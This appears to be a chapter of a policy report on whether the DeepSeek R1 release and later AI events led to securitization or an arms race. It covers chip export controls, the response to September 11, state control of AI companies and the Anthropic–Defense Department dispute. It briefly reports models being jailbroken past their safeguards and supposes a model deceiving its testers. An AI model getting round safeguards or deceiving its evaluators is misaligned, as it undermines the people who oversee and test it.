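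### What the $5.6 million paid for

Many news reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million to train. The figure came from DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month earlier, and it described V3. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million hours × $2 = $5.576 million.

The report states that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Guo and colleagues later added that turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same rate, so the two runs together cost about $5.9 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion.

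DeepSeek's reported training time for V3 is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate that a model like V3 would need 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Comparisons with the cost of other models were less reliable. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models, but if OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $78 million, as one estimate has it, V3 cost about a fourteenth as much. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an American open model smaller than V3, reports training time because a single dollar figure poorly reflects the resources required. At $2 per GPU hour, that model would have cost $2.75 million.

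People also disputed how much DeepSeek had relied on American models. OpenAI said it had found signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that V3 was trained on web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models, but say they didn't include these answers deliberately.

### What later tests found

In September 2025, CAISI, the American government's AI testing center, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software-engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model also cost 35 percent less to run for similar results, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. An updated R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers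 used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

These results are a poor guide to how far ahead the United States was in January, because CAISI's comparison included GPT-5, which came out in August. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI, also had a message to promote. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates."

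But DeepSeek's own tests point to the same weakness in safeguards. R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 on the HarmBench safety benchmark with the filters DeepSeek uses on its own service, and 35.0 without them. Guo and colleagues attribute much of the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, but anyone who downloads R1 gets it without the filters.

### The market fall

On Monday, January 27, shares of the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than twice the previous one-day record, according to The Edge Singapore. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent and the Nasdaq composite 3.1 percent, but the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7 percent, according to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025). Constellation Energy, which planned to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island to power Microsoft's data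 centers, fell 20.8 percent, Milwaukee Independent reported.

Investors were selling shares in companies that would earn less if AI needed fewer chips and less electricity. The sell-off hurt Nvidia's shareholders, but it didn't show that China had become more dangerous, and cheaper AI could help American companies too. Some analysts expected chip sales to grow, because people often use more of something when it becomes more efficient. Nvidia's shares rose almost 9 percent the next day, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion.

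The sell-off probably drew Washington's attention more than the model did. DeepSeek had published V3's cost in December and released R1 a week before the sell-off, yet Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the Trump administration appeared to have been as surprised as investors.

### One event, many demands

Marc Andreessen, a prominent technology investor, had made the comparison the day before, posting that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment." He had also called R1 a gift to the world because anyone could use it. He didn't call for any action in the Sputnik post, which made it easy for people with opposite aims to repeat.

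Trump told House Republicans on January 27 that the release should be "a wake-up call for our industries." According to a longer account of his remarks in The Daily Wire, he also said he viewed a cheaper method "as a positive," if the reports were true, because American companies could copy it and spend less. He was speaking mainly about business competition. He also reminded his audience that he had just revoked Biden's rules on AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, argued that DeepSeek showed Trump had been right to revoke them.

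Sam Altman of OpenAI called R1 impressive and said that more computing power mattered more than ever. In a March submission to the US government, OpenAI described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state and asked for federal protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that R1 was roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. He thought R1 made export controls on chips more important, because a country that used chips this efficiently would gain a great deal from having millions of them.

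Many members of Congress agreed with Amodei about chips. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked for tighter export controls, as did the leaders of the House committee on China. Others concluded that the controls had failed or had taught Chinese engineers to get more from less computing power. Nvidia called R1 "an excellent AI advancement" on the day its shares fell sharply, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure.

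Most of these people and companies already held their positions before R1. Amodei had co-written an article calling for strict chip controls two weeks before the release, and Nvidia had attacked Biden's last chip rule a week before. OpenAI announced a huge data-center project the day after the release, when few people in Washington were discussing DeepSeek. Each could then cite R1 as new evidence. Because they disagreed, alarm about China didn't favor any single policy.

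### Which measures DeepSeek caused

Device bans were the clearest effect of the release. Within weeks, the US Navy, NASA, Texas, New York and others told staff not to use DeepSeek on official devices, usually because the app stored data in China. Italy blocked the app for ordinary users, and Australia and Taiwan banned it from government systems. American officials already had a precedent in their bans on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app.

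**Bills in Congress.** On January 29, Hawley proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China, with long prison sentences for violators. This came closest to an extraordinary measure, but Congress didn't pass it. A narrower bipartisan bill to ban DeepSeek from all federal devices didn't pass as a separate law either, but the annual defense bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. NOTUS's *China’s DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers* describes members of both parties who saw DeepSeek as a security threat but couldn't agree on what to do. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters that the country was in "a global race for artificial intelligence."

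The United States had limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, and Nvidia had designed slightly weaker ones that were still legal to sell there. DeepSeek trained V3 on one of these, the H800, which the United States banned from sale to China in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the sales. Lawmakers had cited DeepSeek when they asked for this restriction, so R1 probably contributed to the decision, but Biden's officials had already considered restricting the H20.

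The administration reversed itself in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200 in return for 25 percent, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to consider such sales case by case. DeepSeek's release alone can't explain both the restriction and its reversal. Nvidia's lobbying and trade talks with China had more to do with the reversal, as did Sacks's view that Chinese developers should keep depending on American chips. In May 2025, the administration had also withdrawn Biden's last chip rule, which would have limited sales to most of the world.

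**The AI Action Plan.** On January 23, four days before the market fell, Trump gave his officials 180 days to write this plan. They published it on July 23, with more than 90 recommendations, including faster permits for data centers, less regulation, support for open models and better enforcement of chip controls. R1 didn't cause the plan, though it may have affected its contents. For example, the plan required CAISI to test Chinese frontier models, so CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with American ones that September.

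**Private spending.** On January 21, OpenAI had announced Stargate at the White House, a data-center project in which it and its partners said they would invest up to $500 billion. Microsoft and Meta had also announced investments of $80 billion and at least $60 billion before the market fell. After the fall, Alphabet announced $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion. These companies evidently didn't conclude that they needed fewer chips, but their spending was already growing so fast that R1's effect on it is hard to see.

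Altman said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward because of DeepSeek, which is a small, direct example of racing by a company rather than a government. OpenAI released a reasoning model called o3-mini four days after the market fell, but Altman had already said in mid-January that it would be ready in about two weeks.

### The response in China

On the day of R1's release, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. In February, President Xi Jinping invited him and other business leaders to a televised meeting. *China Daily* celebrated a "historic moment" for a Chinese model, and Feng Ji, who runs a video-game studio, said that DeepSeek's work might change the nation's destiny. Adam Segal, a specialist on Chinese technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, observed that despite this pride, nobody in China was claiming that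 the competition was over. Liang had said that his company's biggest problem was getting advanced chips.

Chinese companies hurried too. Alibaba released a model on January 29, the first day of the Lunar New Year, and claimed that it outperformed DeepSeek's V3. In February, it said it would spend 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years. When other countries banned DeepSeek, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman objected that they were stretching the concept of national security.

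The Chinese government also became more protective. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in March that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. After Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. These moves resemble the sixth step, in which a rival answers in kind. But officials were reacting to several years of American chip controls as well as to anything that happened after R1.

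### Was it a Sputnik moment?

People had good reasons to make the comparison. A rival had publicly done something that Americans thought they did best, and this called an American strategy into question. But the response was much smaller in most ways that governments control.

| | Sputnik | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the reaction | Alarm built up over several days | A week after R1 and a month after V3 |
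| New public money | About $2 billion for defense, partly because of Sputnik, and $1.6 billion for education | No emergency spending |
| New institutions | ARPA and NASA within a year | None |
| Duration | Space race lasted over a decade | Shares began to recover in a day, though the dispute over chips continued |

The table leaves out private investment, which pays for most frontier AI development. A president who wanted more AI in 2025 could get much of it by removing obstacles for companies, without asking Congress for money.

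Three think tanks published replies within days or weeks. In CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, Yasir Atalan argued that the release was "not a Sputnik moment, yet," because DeepSeek relied on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built its satellite largely without American help. He also argued that AI improves through a long series of releases, many of which build on published work from both countries, so one success does little to decide the race. He still wanted more spending on AI infrastructure and more precise chip controls, and warned that the next Chinese advance might be a Sputnik moment. He suggested that the Chinese government had probably coordinated R1 with releases from three other companies, but offered no evidence beyond their timing.

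Huw Roberts was more dismissive in *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, written for RUSI, a London defense think tank. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and could combine the rest with their greater computing power. DeepSeek had also bought its chips before the stricter controls of October 2023, so its success didn't prove that those controls had failed. Roberts thought that China might instead overtake the United States gradually, by using cheap AI throughout its economy, or suddenly, through a different approach such as AI modeled on the brain.

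Roberts defined a Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. He was probably right that R1 did not meet that standard, but the original Sputnik is a doubtful case too, since the Soviet Union had beaten the United States into orbit but was still behind in its ability to deliver nuclear weapons. His argument is a reason for governments to stay calm, but they can panic even when a rival has not overtaken them.

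In *DeepSeek*, CFR president Froman (2025) collected conflicting views from his colleagues. Kat Duffy worried that restrictions were pushing China toward cheap, efficient AI that would appeal to most of the world. Michael Horowitz said that export controls generally only give a country time to extend its lead through investment. Rush Doshi said that some people suspected DeepSeek had secretly used better chips, while others believed it had innovated around the controls. Doshi thought it was too early to weaken the controls. Froman ended with a paragraph written by DeepSeek's model, which advised against "knee-jerk protectionism."

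In 2025, American officials could try to slow China down by restricting its supply of American chips. This is an important difference from 1957, when Eisenhower had no way to cut off the Soviet rocket program and the obvious responses were to build more or stay calm. Restricting chips is less directly a form of racing, but it gives China a reason to build its own.

### Ordinary bargaining

Securitization succeeds only if an audience accepts that survival is at stake, to the point where emergency measures become possible. Trump, the speaker with the most authority, never clearly said that survival was at stake, and he even welcomed the release. Some members of Congress came closer, and in April the House committee on China called DeepSeek a profound threat to American security. Both parties accepted that there was some kind of threat, but this didn't lead to a crash program, emergency powers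 or government control of AI companies. Companies lobbied, lawmakers introduced bills that did not pass, and agencies changed their rules and then changed them back.

The chip sales are the best evidence against a successful securitization. A government that believed its survival depended on staying ahead of China in AI would be unlikely to allow sales of better chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The arrangement was unusual, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and critics thought this amounted to one. But officials broke with normal practice to allow trade with the rival, while the claim about an arms race predicts that they would do so to restrict it.

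The threat might have been more persuasive if R1 had done some harm, or if the industry had not already been spending so much. One case is not enough to separate these explanations. Someone who believes that a frightening incident leads to racing can also point out that the United States hardly needed a new crash program when private companies were already running something like one.

The Paris School, which studies office routines, would look at smaller changes, such as those at CAISI. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, whose main task was to study the dangers of advanced AI. The administration renamed it in June 2025, and the following month the Action Plan assigned it to assess Chinese models. Lutnick described CAISI's DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI." CAISI has since also tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

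## Emergency powers, state control of AI companies and secrecy

The DeepSeek release caused no deaths and led to no emergency powers. The US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, is the best recent American example of the fifth step from an incident to an arms race, and of how long extraordinary measures can last. The attacks killed almost 3,000 people, and the government adopted such measures within weeks. It aimed them at terrorists rather than a rival state, so they are a poor guide to whether an AI incident would start a race.

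### The response to September 11

Three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress authorized military force against those responsible, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. The Justice Department then asked for new surveillance and search powers. The House Judiciary Committee approved a milder version 36 to 0, but House leaders replaced it overnight with one closer to what the administration wanted. The Patriot Act passed the House 357 to 66 and the Senate 98 to 1. President George W. Bush signed it 45 days after the attacks, on October 26.

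The act let the FBI obtain business records with the approval of a secret court, and search a home and tell the owner later. It also widened the use of national security letters, which let the FBI demand certain records without asking a judge.

The Department of Homeland Security took longer to create. Bush resisted the idea at first, then proposed the department in June 2002. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 9 that November. The new department combined 22 agencies and about 180,000 employees. The administration requested about $36 billion for the department's first full year, 2004. The request for 2024 was about $103 billion, without adjusting for inflation.

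Congress never voted on the third measure. On October 4, 2001, Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some Americans' international communications without the warrants that a 1978 law required, and to collect phone records in bulk. Officials briefed only a few members of Congress. The public learned of the interceptions in December 2005, when the *New York Times* published an article it had held back for a year after the White House objected. In securitization theory, the enabling audience for this program was a handful of lawyers and officials.

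### Why the measures lasted

Much of the response to the September 11 attacks had been proposed before they happened. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, the Clinton administration asked for wider wiretapping powers, but Congress left most of them out of the resulting law. In early 2001, a commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman proposed a homeland security agency. These earlier proposals help explain how quickly the government acted. They also affected how long the powers lasted, because officials who had wanted the powers for years had no reason to treat them as temporary.

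A new department also has employees, contractors and congressional committees that depend on it. They can defend next year's budget without exaggerating the threat, simply by pointing out that it hasn't gone away.

Secrecy protected the surveillance programs from the courts as well as from voters. In 2013, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to one program because the people suing couldn't show that the government had monitored them. The government kept its targets secret, so almost nobody could have proved they were monitored.

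Congress set 16 of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005, a deadline called a sunset clause. In March 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it later extended the other two several times. A legislator who lets a power expire may be blamed for the next attack, but renewing a useless power carries little risk. The authorization of military force had no expiry date, and later presidents used it against groups that hadn't existed in 2001.

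### What the measures achieved, and how some ended

In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it could not find a case involving a threat to the United States in which the NSA's collection of phone records had changed the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In 2007, the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had often misused national security letters. The FBI requested about 8,500 of these letters in 2000 and about 56,500 in 2004.

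Other measures were more useful. Six months after its report on phone records, the same board concluded that a program aimed at foreigners abroad had helped the government discover and disrupt terrorist plots. No later attack matched the scale of September 11, and supporters can cite this in defense of the whole response, but it doesn't show which measures helped. The oversight bodies that tried to find out usually started years late.

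Some of the powers did end, and the sunset clause helped end them, but only after a leak broke the secrecy. In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that revealed the bulk collection of phone records. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the Patriot Act didn't permit the collection. The section the government relied on was due to expire on June 1, and Congress let it lapse for a day before passing the USA Freedom Act, which ended the bulk program. The NSA stopped using the narrower replacement in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

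Bulk collection lasted 14 years. If advanced AI arrives as quickly as some of its developers expect, a secret program lasting seven years could cover the whole period in which people decide how to control AI.

### From contracts to ownership

After the blackout, a president who wanted control of the AI companies would have a range of tools, from mild to severe.

| Tool | What the government could do | Legal basis | Main limit |
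|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Buy only from companies that accept its terms | Purchasing law | A company can decline to sell |
| Security clearances | Decide who may work on secret projects | Executive orders and contract terms | Applies only to government secrets |
| Limits on release | Require a license before foreigners may use a model | Export-control law | Courts haven't settled whether it covers access to a model |
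| Compelled priority | Make a company fill defense orders first | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Companies may reject some orders |
| Soft nationalization | Combine many such tools until officials share the main decisions | Several laws, plus informal pressure | Each binding order needs its own legal basis |
| Ownership | Buy shares or take over the company | A negotiated purchase or an act of Congress | The Constitution requires fair payment for a taking |

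Noncitizens generally can't get security clearances, and many researchers at American AI companies are noncitizens. A company that required a clearance for all its frontier research would lose some of its best people or have to keep them off that work.

The government tried the third tool in June 2026. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards that blocked requests about hacking and biology. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon told the government it had found a way around the safeguards. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter that required permission before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company switched both models off for its customers.

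The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) calls the letter the most significant American intervention in an AI company's operations until then, and reports doubts about whether export controls can lawfully regulate access to a model. No court ruled on the question, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. It promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved, but objected to making this the normal procedure.

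An executive order signed ten days before the letter had been much less strict. It ruled out licensing and gave the government less time to look at new models than the 90 days in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a voluntary framework for seeing models before their release among the tasks the order set. Companies therefore needed no license to release a model, but less than two weeks later a letter could take their product off the market.

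The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and fill them before other orders. A president could use it to get chips for a secret AI project ahead of other buyers, which would speed up the project. Forcing a company to change its product is harder. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may ordinarily reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. An AI company could argue that it doesn't supply a model without safeguards. The government could answer that this is the same model with different settings, and no court has decided the question.

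The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had already limited what a president could seize without it. On April 8, 1952, hours before steelworkers were due to strike, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that the army in Korea needed steel. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no authority to seize them. The government returned the mills, and the steelworkers struck for more than seven weeks.

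Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest with the support of Congress, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labor disputes and rejected the idea, so Truman was in the weakest position. A president who seized OpenAI by decree after a blackout would face the same objection. But a president who relied on export controls or purchasing rules could point to laws that Congress had passed, so *Youngstown* is a better defense against a sudden takeover than against a gradual one.

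That makes soft nationalization, in which state control grows without state ownership, the more likely route. Officials could station a permanent representative inside each leading company, require approval for the largest training runs, restrict researchers' travel and ask for a veto over major decisions. The government got such a veto over U.S. Steel through a "golden share" in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to a Japanese firm. Companies that need permits, chips and contracts have good reasons to agree to such requests even when no law requires them to.

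Buying AI companies outright would be expensive. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so fair payment for these two alone might be around $2.4 trillion. Small stakes are more plausible. In 2025, the government took about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on the board. Asked whether he might do the same with OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might," according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 percent stake. A minority stake without board seats gives the government little direct control, but it gives it a financial interest in the company's growth.

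### What classification protects and what it hides

Secrecy needs separate treatment because a government can control a company openly, and a company can keep secrets without any government.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the most extreme American example. It created a civilian commission that owned nearly all the material usable in bombs and the plants that produced it. Its category of "restricted data" covered the design of atomic weapons and the production and use of their fuel. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restrictions apply from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen. The worst violations could carry the death penalty. In 1954, Congress loosened the law so that companies could build nuclear power plants.

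Ordinary classification is much narrower. It covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so it would not cover an AI company's own research unless the company did that research under a government contract or Congress passed a law like the 1946 one. However, a 1951 law lets the government keep a private inventor's patent application secret.

Some AI information deserves protection. Someone who steals a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and a report on how a model helped design a pathogen could show others how to make it. But secrecy can endanger the people inside a project. In 1944, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee didn't know what they were making, so they didn't know that storing too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. The physicist Emilio Segrè noticed the danger on a visit. His colleague Richard Feynman then had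 to persuade the army that the plant could not be safe unless its staff were told some of the secret.

Officials can also classify information to avoid embarrassment. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to keep secret any documents about radiation experiments on people that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public got a full account only in the 1990s.

The executive order of June 2026 told the NSA to develop a classified benchmark for measuring how good a model is at hacking. The result decides which models count as "covered." According to Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute complained that a company can refuse to give the government early access but can't see or dispute the test that labels its model. Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training a model to do well on it, but if the test is badly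 designed, the people most likely to notice the mistake won't be able to see the test.

In a fully classified program, the problem would be larger. A cleared researcher who found that a model deceived its testers could tell a superior but could not publish the finding, so researchers at other companies might keep making the same mistake. Outsiders who suspected a problem could not test the model. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, an opinion piece, argues that wartime secrecy similarly suppressed the atomic scientists' objections. For instance, only people who already knew about the project could read Leó Szilárd's 1945 petition against using the bomb on Japan, which the army classified.

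### Plans for a national AI project

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in *The Manhattan Trap*. The commission also wanted multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for what they needed. It had thus chosen its legal tools before any incident, much as the Justice Department had before 2001. Congress has not adopted the plan, but a president who wanted a crash program after a blackout could use it.

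The Genesis Mission was also compared to the Manhattan Project, but it is more modest. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one system, and to use AI on that system for research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. Within a month, 24 organizations had signed agreements to take part, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

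The order deepened the companies' ties to laboratories that also design nuclear weapons, and it gave the Energy Department a reason to ask for larger AI budgets. It didn't create a project to build AGI, and it left the companies in private hands. It also supplied no money, since only Congress can do that. A later government could expand the order into something closer to what the commission wanted.

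### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The sharpest conflict over state control began with a contract between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The department had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, but Anthropic's terms prohibited their use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its chronology from a court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

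Amodei said the department had threatened both to label the company a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act to remove Claude's safeguards. He called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

On February 27, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were supposed to cut ties with it too. The contract at stake, worth up to $200 million, was small for a company of Anthropic's size, but losing every customer that also sold to the military would have hurt far more. In court, government lawyers narrowed the ban considerably, saying that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to *Developments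 in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws, and the results differed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the first designation in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim." Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Lin found the government had punished the company for its public criticism. One piece of evidence was a department memo that had raised Anthropic's risk level because the company talked to the press. Lin also found that the department had misunderstood how Claude works, and that Anthropic could easily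 have corrected the misunderstanding if asked.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2 to 1. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the department remove Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, since it has overturned similar rulings before. The administration opposed the request on November 18.

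If the appeals ruling stands, it could affect many developers besides Anthropic. Every careful developer trains its models to refuse some tasks, so under the majority's reasoning a safeguard could be grounds for exclusion. A developer that wanted military contracts would have a reason to promise fewer safeguards.

The dispute is weak evidence for the larger claim, though. No AI incident caused the dispute, and the government wasn't accusing a foreign state of anything. Courts heard the case in public while the company kept selling its models to nearly everyone else. Officials invoked national security to win an argument about who decides how the military uses AI, not to speed up its development.

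### Who should control the most capable models

The best argument for state control is security. A company can't run a counterintelligence service, and in a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, RAND judged that developers would need help from the national security agencies to withstand the most capable foreign spies. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead relied on this point, because a lead that China could steal would give the United States no extra time for caution.

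Accountability is another reason to nationalize AI companies. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut a budget, but the public can't vote out the head of an AI company. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues from the left that oligarchs should not own something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. A single public project might also end the race among American companies. If five companies are close together, each can say that pausing would give the others the lead. The director of a combined project could pause without worrying about an American competitor.

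These arguments partly conflict, because protecting weights from spies requires secrecy, and secrecy weakens the accountability that is supposed to make state control better than private control. The president, a secret court and congressional committees oversaw the phone-records program, yet it took a leak to end it. *The Manhattan Trap* adds that whoever controlled a superintelligence built by the state would also gain enormous power at home, possibly more than elections and courts could restrain. Private companies pose this risk too, but several companies can at least check one another.

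Adam Thierer's broader objection, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is that people call for central control, or even state ownership, during every major technological revolution. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the current calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Governments did take control of nuclear weapons, and few people think private companies should sell them.

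In *Locked Down*, an essay written after the Hugging Face attack, Anton Leicht doubts that the choice is still open. He thinks the dangers are real and that officials will respond to each with another restriction. The typical restriction begins as an overreach and is scaled back after protests, but part of it remains. The Fable 5 affair fits this pattern, since the export controls lasted less than three weeks but Anthropic's promise about future models remained. Leicht expects officials to stop needing formal powers. If the NSA sees every model before release, it can delay one by taking longer over its tests.

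He would rather divide this power than oppose it. He thinks civilian agencies such as CAISI should stay involved, because once the important facts are classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they are competent to decide. He wants independent evaluators to become so good that the government has no excuse to do everything in secret, and he wants legal protection for whistleblowers. He also wants a body that can compel evidence about AI incidents without regulating anyone, like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

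His prediction that control will keep growing rests on a few months of events under one administration, and the history after 2001 is more mixed than he suggests, since some powers did shrink. But his remedies don't depend on the prediction, because independent evaluators and whistleblowers would be useful even if the government lost interest in AI.

Leicht most urgently recommends that Congress pass a modest AI law before the next crisis. He cites the Patriot Act as an example of a law written in a hurry. A law written in calmer times could set limits, require public reports and put real expiry dates on emergency powers. It would also settle some of the legal questions that now make a president hesitate. A president who acted under such a law after a blackout would have a much stronger legal basis than Truman had when he seized the steel mills, so its limits would matter a great deal.

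## Whether racing would follow, and whether it would raise the risk

Suppose that after the blackout the president finds enough legal authority to start a crash program in AI, and wants it only to protect the country. Officials in Beijing can't know this. They see their main rival spending heavily on systems that can break into power grids, so they start their own program. American officials take this as proof that they were right to worry.

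Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe and provoke a response. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that its severity depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A border fort creates only a mild dilemma because it protects its owner but can't be used to invade the neighboring country. When attacking is easier and preparations for it look the same as preparations for defense, even two states that only want to be left alone have reason to arm.

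Charles Glaser argued that arming in this situation is sometimes rational even if the rival arms in response, while in other cases restraint or arms control would serve a state better. Paul Scharre draws on this work in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

### Which conditions hold for AI

Attackers probably have the advantage when the target is infrastructure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains that power and water companies may run software with known flaws for years, because they can't shut a system down to update it or because its developer has gone out of business. An AI that finds flaws quickly helps an attacker of such a system more than it helps the owner. Software that gets frequent updates, such as a web browser, can be more resilient, so the advantage depends partly on how much a country spends on maintenance.

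In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a country reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its control systems off the network, and nobody could test such an attack beforehand. If he is right, a country could use its lead in AI to black out a city but could not safely invade a nuclear power. Karl Mueller adds in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear of such a strike could still start a war.

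Jervis's other condition also looks unfavorable for AI in general. The same model can repair a program or attack it, using the same chips in the same data center. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection, think traditional arms control suits AI badly because inspectors would need deep access to each country's military and economic secrets. A project to build superintelligence may be easier to recognize. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that it would need the very largest data centers, which satellites can see, but concedes that this could change if developers learned to spread the training over many sites or use much less computing power.

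A rival has more reason to hurry if an early lead in AI lasts. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that such leads don't last. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much computing power for AI. He attributes this to falling costs, openly published models and researchers who change jobs.

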